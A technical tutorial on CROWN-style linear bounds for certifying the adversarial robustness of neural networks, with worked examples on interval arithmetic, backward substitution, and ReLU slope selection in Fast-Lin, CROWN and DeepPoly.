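# Constant-time linear bounds for single neurons in CROWN-style neural network verification

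## What a certified bound on a neural network is

Neural network verification proves that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some set. The set can be infinite, so testing inputs one at a time cannot establish this. For an image classifier, the statement is usually robustness, which means that no small change to a given picture can change its label. The CROWN family of methods proves such statements quickly by enclosing each nonlinear unit of the network between two straight lines.

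Interest in robustness goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers. These are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network's answer changes. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that few came with a guarantee and that stronger attacks broke many. Robustness also has the advantage that it can be stated mathematically, whereas Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is hopelessly difficult to do the same for when a picture shows a dog.

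### The ball, the margin and the radius

A network receives a grey-scale image as a list of numbers x₀, one brightness per pixel. A perturbation is a second list that an attacker adds to x₀, and a norm measures the perturbation's size. The l₁ norm adds up the absolute changes, the l₂ norm is the Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel. The l_p ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every input x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε. For l∞, the ball is a box in which each pixel can move up or down by up to ε, independently of the others.

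The network produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let c be the predicted class and t any other class. The margin is f_c(x) − f_t(x), and the label cannot switch to t while the margin is positive. So the network is robust on the ball exactly when the smallest margin over the ball is positive for every t.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.7 on the left and x₂ = 0.4 on the right, and a network decides which side is brighter. Its score for "left" is 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.8 and its score for "right" is x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.5, so "left" wins by a margin of x₁ − x₂ = 0.3. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the worst attack darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one by ε each, which reduces the margin to 0.3 − 2ε. The margin stays positive until ε reaches 0.15, where both pixels are at 0.55 and the scores tie. The smallest perturbation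 that can upset the label, called the minimum adversarial distortion, is therefore 0.15.

We can't read this number off the weights of a real network, but we can bound it from both sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which a method proves that the classification cannot change, gives a lower bound (hence the name "certified lower bound" in many papers). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, finds the certified radius by binary search. The algorithm fixes ε, computes a proven lower bound on f_c and a proven upper bound on f_t, and raises ε if the lower bound is still greater. It does this for each rival class and keeps the smallest radius.

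### Why exact answers are expensive

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result y through an activation function. The most common is ReLU, max(0, y), which is active (it returns its input) when y is positive and inactive (it returns zero) otherwise. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, can then answer the verification question in polynomial time. But each undecided ReLU doubles the number of combinations of states, so forty of them allow about a trillion.

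No known algorithm avoids this growth in general. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the exact verifier Reluplex, stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). A problem is in NP if a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given a short hint. Katz and colleagues used the offending input as the hint, without showing that it has a limited number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive ReLUs, which reduces the check to solving a linear program. They also repaired the proof of NP-hardness, in which a small sub-network failed to force its input to be 0 or 1 as intended.

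Their hardness result holds even for networks with a single layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. But if the number of ReLUs is capped, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists. A certificate shows that none exists, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists deciding this as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. In much of the literature, "verification is NP-complete" can refer to either problem.

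Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the radius is hard, at least for l₁ perturbations. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons. Any fast method must therefore be very loose on some networks. This is a worst-case result, and bounds on trained networks are often tighter. On small trained networks, the same paper's fast bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact radius and took less than a ten-thousandth of Reluplex's time. Reluplex could take hours for one data point on a network of 300 neurons.

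### What a sound but incomplete method gives up

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) calls a proof method sound if every statement it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. CROWN and its relatives are sound but not complete. Any robustness they certify is therefore proven, but a failure to certify means only that the bound was too loose to decide, and the network may still be robust.

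This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because complete verifiers use the same quickly computed bounds internally. The verifier α,β-CROWN, described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), first runs an attack to look for a counterexample and then tries one incomplete pass. It splits the input region only if both fail, and then bounds each piece separately, sometimes tens of thousands of them. Tighter lines around each neuron reduce the number of pieces needed.

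The soundness theorems assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the simplest possible case, a long sum. For such a sum, CROWN-type methods fall back on interval arithmetic, adding the terms in an order that the verifier defines. The paper concludes that these methods are not sound in general for the deployed network.

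### What interval arithmetic loses

Interval arithmetic is the crudest sound method. It gives every input to a layer a lower and an upper limit, then computes limits on the layer's outputs. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on its output.

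In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the left pixel lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the right one between 0.3 and 0.5. The "left" score then lies between 1.5 and 2.1, and the "right" score between 1.2 and 1.8. These are the narrowest correct ranges for each score. Subtracting them only shows that the margin lies between −0.3 and 0.9, so the proof fails, even though the true margin x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

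The score of 1.5 for "left" requires both pixels at their darkest, and the score of 1.8 for "right" requires both at their brightest, so no single image can produce both scores. Interval arithmetic computes each range separately and ignores that both sums depend on the same pixels, which researchers call the dependency problem. Here it shrinks the certified radius from 0.15 to 0.05. The weights come from an illustration in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), where the inputs run from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Interval arithmetic bounds that output between −5 and 7, while the true range is −1 to 3. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which interval arithmetic returns a whole range for the sum of x and −x even though the sum is always zero.

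With each further layer the excess feeds into the next calculation and grows. The remedy is to carry formulas in place of numbers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) does this by recording each neuron as an expression in the network's inputs, so that 2x₁ + x₂ minus x₁ + 2x₂ cancels to x₁ − x₂ before anyone inserts a limit. For weighted sums this is exact. (Zhang and colleagues recommend the same trick at the output: subtract the rival's final weights from the predicted class's weights, and bound the margin as one quantity.)

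Activation functions make the expressions nonlinear, as in max(0, x₁ − x₂). *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) names two sources of looseness, lost dependencies and the over-approximation of activation functions. CROWN-style methods replace the activation with straight lines, which keep the expressions linear from the output back to the input. This introduces some over-approximation but avoids most of the lost dependencies.

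### Two lines around a curve

A neuron's pre-activation, y, is the number that enters its activation function, σ. The pre-activation interval [l, u] consists of proven lower and upper limits on y that hold for every permitted network input. A linear bound pair is two straight lines, h_L and h_U, such that h_L(y) ≤ σ(y) ≤ h_U(y) for every y in [l, u]. The lines may cross the curve outside the interval, since y never goes there. The result stays sound but becomes looser if the interval is wider than necessary, and it is no longer guaranteed if the interval excludes values that y can take.

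The lines available as bounds depend on how the curve bends. A function is convex where it bends upwards, like a bowl, and concave where it bends downwards, like a dome. The secant is the line through the two endpoints of the graph on [l, u]. A tangent touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there. On a convex stretch, the secant lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it. On a concave stretch, the reverse is true.

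The function tanh is concave between y = 0 and y = 2, where it rises from 0 to about 0.96. The secant through the two endpoints has slope 0.48 and lies below the curve. The tangent at the midpoint, y = 1, touches the curve at height 0.76 with slope 0.42 and lies above it everywhere else, at height 0.34 at the left end and 1.18 at the right. The curve therefore lies between the two lines, and the rest of the calculation uses only these lines in place of the curve.

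Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are S-shaped, meaning they are increasing, convex below zero and concave above it. When l is negative and u is positive, the interval is called a crossing interval, and the simple recipe fails. For example, the secant of tanh between −2 and 2 crosses the curve at the origin, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. ReLU poses a different difficulty because it has a kink at zero. On intervals that do not cross zero, ReLU is a straight line, so both bounds can equal it exactly.

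### What "constant time per neuron" means

A rule for choosing the lines takes constant time per neuron if it computes them from l and u in a fixed number of operations, with no search, solver or gradient descent. For example, the standard upper line for a crossing ReLU has slope u/(u − l) and passes through zero at y = l, so a subtraction and a division determine it, whatever the size of the network.

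"Constant time" describes choosing the lines that bound a single neuron once l and u are known, not verification as a whole. Computing l and u requires bounding all the earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues put the whole pass at order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. For four layers of 1,024 neurons, that is about 17 billion elementary steps, compared with about 4,000 choices of lines, one per neuron. The search for the certified radius repeats the pass for each ε it tries.

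Methods differ in how they arrive at the lines, and descriptions such as "fast" or "efficient" blur the differences.

| How the method finds the lines | What happens at a neuron | Constant time per neuron? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed formula | Slope and height follow directly from l, u and values of the function | Yes |
| Fixed number of iterations | The same small number of refinement steps every time | Yes, at a higher price |
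| Table lookup | The program reads a stored tangent point and rounds it to the safe side | Yes, once the table exists |
| Binary search | The program halves a range until it meets a chosen tolerance | Not strictly; the step count depends on the range and the tolerance |
| Gradient search | The program adjusts slopes repeatedly to improve the output bound | No; each adjustment needs another pass over the network |
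| Linear programming | A solver optimises under the constraints of many neurons together | No |

CROWN only partly meets this standard. Its ReLU rule is a closed formula, but for S-shaped functions on crossing intervals it uses an endpoint tangent, a line that passes through one endpoint of the graph and touches the curve at another point. Zhang and colleagues find the touching point by binary search. Stopping that search after a fixed number of halvings, on the side where the line does not cross the curve, makes the rule constant-time and keeps it sound.

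This family of methods developed within about two years. Weng and colleagues published Fast-Lin, for ReLU only, in 2018. Later that year, much the same team extended it to general activation functions in CROWN. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues developed DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) in parallel, drawing on program analysis. Like CROWN, DeepPoly gives every neuron a lower and an upper line. Later work added rules for newer activation functions and for units with several inputs, as well as searches that tune the slopes. The backward pass in α,β-CROWN still applies a closed-form pair of lines at each node. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation it requires to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

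## From bounds on single neurons to a bound on the whole network

CROWN combines the linear bounds on single neurons into a bound on the network's output by backward substitution. It starts at the output and replaces each layer with its linear bounds until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show every step.

### Two neurons by hand

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons have pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the network's output is y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). We want to know the smallest value y can take.

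Over the input square, z₁ runs from −1.5 to 2.5 and z₂ from −2 to 2, so both are crossing intervals. ReLU(z₁) has the coefficient +1 in y, so a lower bound on y needs a line below it. Any line a·z₁ with a slope a between 0 and 1 qualifies, and methods differ in how they pick a. ReLU(z₂) has the coefficient −1, so y is low when ReLU(z₂) is high, and the bound needs the line above it, 0.5(z₂ + 2). Together,

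y ≥ a·z₁ − 0.5(z₂ + 2).

Writing z₁ and z₂ in terms of the inputs turns this into

y ≥ (a − 0.5)x₁ + (a + 0.5)x₂ + 0.5a − 1.

The right-hand side is linear, so it is smallest when each input is at one end of its range. The x₂ term can subtract up to a + 0.5, and the x₁ term up to |a − 0.5|. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.5a − 2 when a ≤ 0.5, and −1.5a − 1 when a > 0.5.

The best slope, a = 0.5, gives a lower bound of −1.75 on y, whose true minimum is −1.5. Interval arithmetic gives −2, because it pairs the lowest value of ReLU(z₁), which is 0, with the highest value of ReLU(z₂), which is 2. No input produces both, because ReLU(z₂) reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where ReLU(z₁) is 0.5.

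At that corner, y is −1.5, the upper line equals ReLU(z₂), and the lower line is 0.25 below ReLU(z₁). At x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −1, y is also −1.5, but the lower line is exact and the upper line is 0.25 too high. At both points, this 0.25 error accounts for the difference between −1.75 and −1.5.

The slope strongly affects how tight the bound is. With a = 0 the bound is −2, no better than interval arithmetic, and with a = 1 it is −2.5, which is worse. All of these bounds are sound.

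An upper bound on y uses the opposite lines, 0.625(z₁ + 1.5) above ReLU(z₁) and a line b·z₂ below ReLU(z₂). For any b up to 0.625, the bound is 2.5, which is the true maximum.

### The recursion

For a deeper network, we repeat the same two steps. In a network with m layers, layer k has weights W⁽ᵏ⁾ and biases b⁽ᵏ⁾. Its pre-activations are z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾r⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, where r⁽⁰⁾ is the input x. Its outputs are r⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(z⁽ᵏ⁾), except in the last layer, which has no activation function. An output score, or the margin between two scores, is therefore a weighted sum v·r⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + d. For a single score, v is that score's row of W⁽ᵐ⁾ and d is its bias. For a margin, v is the difference between the two classes' rows and d is the difference between their biases.

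To find a lower bound, work through the layers from k = m − 1 down to 1:

1. Look at the sign of each coefficient vᵢ. If it is positive or zero, take the slope sᵢ and the intercept tᵢ of neuron i's lower line. If it is negative, take those of its upper line.
2. Insert the lines. The coefficient on zᵢ becomes vᵢsᵢ, and the constant d grows by vᵢtᵢ for each neuron.
3. Insert the definition of z⁽ᵏ⁾, which multiplies the coefficients by the weights and adds the biases to the constant.

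In symbols, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, one round is

v⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = (v⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊙ s⁽ᵏ⁾) W⁽ᵏ⁾

d⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = d⁽ᵏ⁾ + v⁽ᵏ⁾·t⁽ᵏ⁾ + (v⁽ᵏ⁾ ⊙ s⁽ᵏ⁾)·b⁽ᵏ⁾.

In the two-neuron network, v starts as (1, −1) and d as 0. The slopes are (a, 0.5) and the intercepts are (0, 1). One round gives the coefficients (a − 0.5, a + 0.5) and the constant 0.5a − 1, as before. For an upper bound, step 1 uses the opposite lines.

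This gives the main theorem of Zhang and colleagues, that every output has explicit lower and upper bounds that are linear in the input and hold everywhere in the ball. The proof is short. Step 3 is an equality, so it doesn't loosen the bound. When deriving the lower bound, Step 2 can only lower the expression, because it replaces the activation with its lower bound where the coefficient is positive and its upper bound where the coefficient is negative. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) state this as an invariant, that the current expression still bounds the original quantity after every step. The argument also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication.

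The sign in step 1 is the sign of the accumulated coefficient, which sums the effect of neuron i along every path to the output. The algorithm can therefore use a neuron's lower line when bounding one class and its upper line when bounding another.

### From a linear function to a number

What remains is to minimise v·x + d over the l_p ball of radius ε around x₀. At the centre the value is v·x₀ + d. A perturbation δ changes it by v·δ, and the largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause is, by definition, the dual norm of v. For the l_p norm, this is the l_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So

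lower bound = v·x₀ + d − ε‖v‖_q,

and the upper bound adds ε‖v‖_q to the centre value of its own linear function.

Nearly all uses involve one of three norms. In an l∞ ball, every input can move by ε at once, so the worst perturbation moves each input against the sign of its coefficient and lowers the linear function by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients (q = 1). In an l₁ ball, the inputs share a total change of ε, and the worst perturbation applies all of it to the input with the largest absolute coefficient (q = ∞). The l₂ norm is its own dual (q = 2), and the worst perturbation points opposite to v.

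The square in the example is the l∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. At a = 0.5 the coefficients are (0, 1) and the constant is −0.75, so the formula gives −0.75 − 1 = −1.75.

### Why the intervals come first

The lines around a neuron depend on its pre-activation interval, which depends on the earlier layers. In the example, the intervals were easy to find because z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of the inputs. In general, the dual-norm formula gives exact intervals for the first hidden layer. These intervals determine that layer's lines, and a backward pass from each neuron in the second layer then gives the second layer's intervals. The procedure continues layer by layer to the output, with new backward passes at each layer.

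Each hidden neuron needs a lower and an upper bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this can mean millions of sub-problems for a practical network, so each one has to take little computation.

Errors in early intervals carry forward to every later layer. Suppose y feeds another ReLU. At the kink, where the ReLU is zero, its standard upper line has height −lu/(u − l). This height is 0.94 with the true interval for y, from −1.5 to 2.5. It rises to 1.03 if the lower end is −1.75, the best backward bound, and to 1.11 if it is −2, the bound from interval arithmetic.

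### Searching for the certified radius

CROWN finds the radius, the largest ε at which the margin stays positive, by binary search instead of solving the closed form for ε. Although ε appears explicitly in the closed form, v and d also depend on it, because a larger ball widens the intervals [l, u] and so moves the lines.

The two-neuron network shows both effects if y is taken as a margin and the ball is centred on the origin, where y = 0.5. As long as ε is below 0.25, z₁ stays positive and ReLU(z₁) equals z₁, so the slope a plays no role. The interval for z₂ runs from −2ε to 2ε, and its upper line is 0.5z₂ + ε. Substitution gives

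y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5 − ε.

Minimising over the l∞ ball subtracts another 2ε, which leaves 0.5 − 3ε. Two thirds of the loss comes from the attacker's freedom to move the inputs and one third from the looser line. In a binary search over ε, verification fails at 0.2, succeeds at 0.1 and 0.15, and then fails at 0.175. The search converges to 1/6.

The same calculation works for the other norms, where both the dual norm and the interval for z₂ change:

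| Norm of the ball | Dual norm of (0.5, 1.5) | Interval for z₂ | Lower bound on y | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l₁ | 1.5 | ±ε | 0.5 − 2ε | 0.25 |
| l₂ | 1.58 | ±1.41ε | 0.5 − 2.29ε | 0.219 |
| l∞ | 2 | ±2ε | 0.5 − 3ε | 0.167 |

The true radius is 0.25 in all three cases, because lowering x₂ alone by 0.25 brings y to zero and has size 0.25 in every norm. So the certificate is exact for l₁ and a third too small for l∞. Interval arithmetic would certify only 0.125 for l∞.

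In larger networks, the bound may not fall smoothly as ε grows, because a rule for choosing slopes can switch from one line to another. The search is still sound because each ε that passes has its own complete proof. At worst, the search misses a larger radius that would also have passed.

### Forward propagation and CROWN-IBP

Running a backward pass from every layer takes most of the computation, and several methods avoid it. Forward propagation keeps two linear functions of the input for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound, and uses them to build the next layer's functions, so it visits each layer only once. The drawback is that it fixes each neuron's bounds before accounting for how later layers use that neuron.

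Forward propagation can give a looser bound than backward substitution, even with the same lines for each neuron. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and let r = ReLU(x). The next layer has two neurons, p = ReLU(3r + 2) and q = ReLU(2r + 2), which are always active. The output p − q therefore equals r, and its minimum is 0. Backward substitution first combines the coefficients on r into 3 − 2 = 1, then replaces r with its lower line. With slope 0, this gives the exact minimum, 0. Forward propagation replaces r separately in each neuron, using the lower line in p and the upper line, 0.5(x + 1), in q. The resulting lower bound is 0 − (x + 1), which falls to −2 at x = 1. Interval arithmetic also gives −2.

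*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* treats forward propagation and CROWN as two ends of a scale. A backward pass can stop after any number of layers and insert the linear functions already stored at the layer it has reached. Forward propagation stops after one layer, while CROWN continues to the input. The paper's supplement contains the proofs.

CROWN-IBP saves computation by finding the intervals of all hidden layers with interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), and running a single backward pass, from the output. This works because the lines only need valid intervals, whatever method produced them. In the small network above, interval arithmetic shows that p and q are active, so CROWN-IBP also finds the exact minimum of 0. On networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs, it gives the same result as full CROWN, since interval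 arithmetic is exact for the first layer's pre-activations. In deeper networks, its intervals are usually wider. CROWN-LBP, a related hybrid, computes the hidden layers' intervals by forward propagation.

Interval arithmetic is a special case of backward substitution that uses horizontal lines at the heights σ(l) and σ(u). The supplement proves that forward propagation and CROWN-IBP are at least as tight as interval arithmetic, that CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as forward propagation, and that CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP. The comparison of CROWN-LBP with forward propagation holds for any shared lines with non-negative slopes, but the other proofs assume a lower line of slope 0 for every crossing ReLU. Such a line is never below the horizontal one that interval arithmetic uses. A steeper line is above the horizontal one for positive inputs and below it for negative inputs, so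 the proofs do not apply to it. In the two-neuron network, CROWN's usual rule sets a = 1 for z₁ and gives a lower bound of −2.5, which is looser than interval arithmetic's −2.

### Zonotopes and error terms

Another group of methods gives both lines of a neuron the same slope. Salman and colleagues place Fast-Lin, DeepZ and the verifier Neurify in this group. The activation then equals one linear expression plus an error between zero and the fixed vertical distance between the lines. For z₁ in the two-neuron network, the shared slope is 0.625 and the error e₁ lies between 0 and 0.9375. For z₂ the slope is 0.5 and the error e₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output becomes

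y = 0.125x₁ + 1.125x₂ + 0.3125 + e₁ − e₂.

The possible values of such expressions form a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments to a centre point. A single expression gives both the upper bound, 2.5, and the lower bound, −1.94. The lower bound is weaker than the −1.75 available at a = 0.5, because the shared slope fixes a. CROWN and DeepPoly don't require a shared slope, and Salman and colleagues credit this for the two methods' better results.

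The verifier VeriNet also propagates one expression per neuron. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio describe this method, which they adopt from a later version of Neurify. VeriNet computes the expression as if every earlier neuron were on its lower line. A separate error matrix records, for each earlier neuron, the most that the expression could change if that neuron were on its upper line instead. The algorithm adds all the negative errors to the expression to get a lower bound, and all the positive errors to get an upper bound.

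Keeping the errors separate preserves much of the cancellation that plain forward propagation loses. In the network with p and q, give both lines around r the slope 0.5, so that r = 0.5x + e with e between 0 and 0.5. Then p contains 3e and q contains 2e. If the algorithm bounds p and q separately, p − q can fall to −1.5. If it subtracts the errors first, only +e remains, and the lower bound is −0.5, the same as backward substitution gives with these lines. Henriksen and Lomuscio formalise this subtraction for comparing two classes. (Their lemma, as printed, sums the negative error differences, but an upper bound on the rival's lead requires the positive ones.)

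The scheme also allows lines that are not parallel, which S-shaped functions often require, but it records only the largest gap between them. Suppose the lower line for ReLU(z₂) is 0. The gap to the upper line grows from 0 at z₂ = −2 to 2 at z₂ = 2, but the error entry is 2 throughout. This in effect replaces the upper line with a horizontal line at 2, whereas backward substitution would have kept its slope.

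### When a linear program gives the same answer

One could also bound the network's output by giving the lines to a solver as constraints in a linear program. The variables are the inputs, the pre-activations and the layer outputs. The constraints are the network's weighted sums, two line inequalities for each neuron, and the intervals l ≤ z ≤ u. For an l₂ ball, the input constraint is curved, so the program is not strictly linear. The solver optimizes over all neurons together, while backward substitution processes each layer once and never revisits a choice. Salman and colleagues call backward substitution greedy and show that the same recursion appears in the dual problem, where every permitted setting of the dual variables gives a valid bound.

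Greedy methods often miss the optimum, but this one does not. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, prove that backward substitution returns the exact optimum of the linear program under three conditions:

- each neuron has exactly one lower and one upper line;
- both methods use the same lines;
- each neuron keeps the same lines whichever later neuron the algorithm is bounding, including when it computes the intervals. Lyu and colleagues call this self-consistency.

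Step 1 of the recursion shows why. Once the earlier layers are fixed, each neuron's output can move freely between its two lines, so the minimum puts it on one of them, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Backward substitution ignores only the interval constraints. Under self-consistency, the intervals were computed from the same lines, so the line inequalities already imply them and giving them to the solver doesn't improve the bound.

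A linear programming solver can give a tighter bound than backward substitution when the intervals come from another method. Suppose y feeds one more ReLU, its interval (−2 to 2.5) comes from interval arithmetic, and the lower lines for ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(y) both have slope 1. Backward substitution bounds ReLU(y) from below by y, and y by −2.5, so its lower bound is −2.5. The linear program has the same lines but also the constraint y ≥ −2, so its lower bound is −2. Lyu and colleagues observed such differences in practice. A solver can also give a tighter bound if it receives several lower lines per neuron, but this takes much more computation.

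## ReLU units: parallel lines and adaptive slopes

In the two-neuron network, changing the slope a of a single lower line moved the bound from −1.75 to −2.5. For a ReLU with known l and u, this slope is the only thing left to choose.

### Three cases

If l is zero or more, the neuron is always active and both lines equal y. If u is zero or less, it is always inactive and both lines equal 0. The lines introduce error only when l is negative and u is positive. Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) point out in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* that when the perturbation is small, l and u have the same sign for most ReLUs, which makes line-based methods more accurate.

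On a crossing interval, an upper line must have a height of at least 0 at y = l and at least u at y = u. The secant has exactly these heights. It rises by u over a width of u − l, so

h_U(y) = u(y − l)/(u − l).

The secant is never below ReLU. For negative y it is at least 0, because y ≥ l. For positive y, the condition y ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l) simplifies to y ≤ u. The secant equals ReLU at l and u, so any other valid upper line is at or above the secant at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between. The secant is thus the best upper line regardless of the rest of the network.

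There is more choice for the lower line. Every line ay with a between 0 and 1 is sound, because ay is at most 0 for negative y and at most y for positive y. Any other sound lower line is looser than one of these. A line with slope greater than 1 can't exceed u at the right end, so it lies below the line y on the rest of the interval. A line with negative slope can't exceed 0 at the left end, so it lies below 0 on the rest. A line with slope between 0 and 1 can't pass above the origin, so the tightest line for each such slope passes through it.

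### Fast-Lin's parallel lines

Fast-Lin sets a = u/(u − l), which is also the slope of the upper line, so the two lines are parallel and the vertical gap between them is −lu/(u − l) across the whole interval. With l = −1 and u = 2, the slope and the gap are both 2/3.

No other parallel pair is closer together. If both lines have slope a and the lower one passes through the origin, the upper one must lie on or above the ReLU at both l and u, so the vertical gap between them must be at least a|l| and at least (1 − a)u. The first bound grows with a and the second shrinks, so the gap is smallest when they are equal, at a = u/(u − l).

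Weng and colleagues say they use parallel lines for computational efficiency. In the first step of backward substitution, the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which line to insert. When the lines are parallel, the sign affects only the intercept, so the lower and upper bounds on the output have the same coefficients, and one chain of matrix products gives both. The slopes also stay the same whichever later neuron the algorithm is bounding, so a program can save the product of a layer's weights and slopes and reuse it for the next layer.

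Lines with different slopes do not have this advantage. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) explains that in CROWN, the slopes in the matrix products vary with the layer and the neuron under analysis. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, use parallel lines and store one list of matrices where CROWN needs four. Parallel lines reduce the computation by a constant factor, but the computation still grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's.

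Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same bounds from the dual of a linear program. Weng and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that Wong and Kolter justify the choice of bounds quite differently.

### The adaptive slope

CROWN drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. Zhang and colleagues choose the lower line's slope, a, for each neuron to minimize the area between that line and ReLU.

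This area consists of two triangles that meet at the origin. To the left of zero, ReLU is 0 and the line falls to al at the end of the interval. The triangle there has base |l| and height a|l|, so its area is al²/2. To the right, ReLU climbs to u but the line only reaches au, which leaves a triangle of area (1 − a)u²/2. The total is

al²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2 = u²/2 + a(l² − u²)/2.

The total area is linear in a, so its minimum is at one end of the range from 0 to 1, and one comparison per neuron, between u and |l|, determines the slope. If u is greater than |l|, the area shrinks as a grows, so the best slope is 1. If u is less than |l|, the best slope is 0. When the two are equal, every slope gives the same area, and CROWN uses 1.

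For l = −1 and u = 2, the areas are:

| Slope a | Left triangle | Right triangle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adaptive) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 (parallel) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Substituting the parallel slope into the formula gives an area of |l|u/2. The adaptive slope gives l²/2 or u²/2, whichever is smaller. The ratio of the parallel area to the adaptive area is the larger of |l| and u divided by the smaller, so the adaptive slope helps most on lopsided intervals. This ratio is 20 for l = −0.1 and u = 2, and 2 for l = −1 and u = 2. For l = −2 and u = 2 it is 1, so the two areas are equal.

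### DeepPoly's version

DeepPoly uses almost the same rule. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) starts from a triangle, the tightest convex shape around a crossing ReLU. The secant bounds the ReLU from above, and the lines 0 and y bound it from below. Keeping both lower lines would preserve more information, but a weighted sum of neurons with p positive coefficients would then have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds after a single substitution.

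DeepPoly therefore keeps one lower line per neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. This area is u(u − l)/2 with the line 0 and |l|(u − l)/2 with the line y. For l = −1 and u = 2, the areas are 3 and 1.5. Each is 1 larger than in CROWN's calculation because it includes the triangle between ReLU and the secant. Both candidates include the same triangle, so the two methods make the same choice.

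DeepPoly also stores numerical limits on each neuron's output so that it can choose the next ReLU's line in constant time. With slope 1, the stored lower limit is l, which is negative even though a ReLU never returns a negative number, because the limits must cover every value the lines allow and the line y allows negative values.

The two methods differ only in ties, where DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1. This choice can determine whether a proof succeeds, as in a small network from Singh and colleagues' paper. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its first two neurons are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both pre-activation intervals run from −2 to 2, so both neurons are ties. The network adds the two outputs and applies another ReLU, and the margin is the result plus 1.

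With slope 0, the sum is at least 0 and the margin at least 1, which is exact. With slope 1, the lower bound on the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The upper bound on the sum is 3, so the last ReLU's input interval now crosses zero, and that ReLU also gets slope 1. The lower bound on the margin then falls to −1, so the proof fails.

Exact ties should be rare in trained networks because their weights are seldom round numbers. But the example also shows that when u and |l| are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can switch the adaptive slope from 0 to 1, while the parallel slope would hardly change.

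### Leaky ReLU and absolute value

Leaky ReLU returns y for positive inputs and cy for negative ones, where c is a small positive number such as 0.01. Zhang and colleagues mention it as an easy extension. The upper line is again the secant, now with slope (u − cl)/(u − l), and the lower line is ay with a between c and 1. The lost area is (a − c)l²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2. The best slope for the lower line is therefore 1 if u is at least |l|, and c otherwise.

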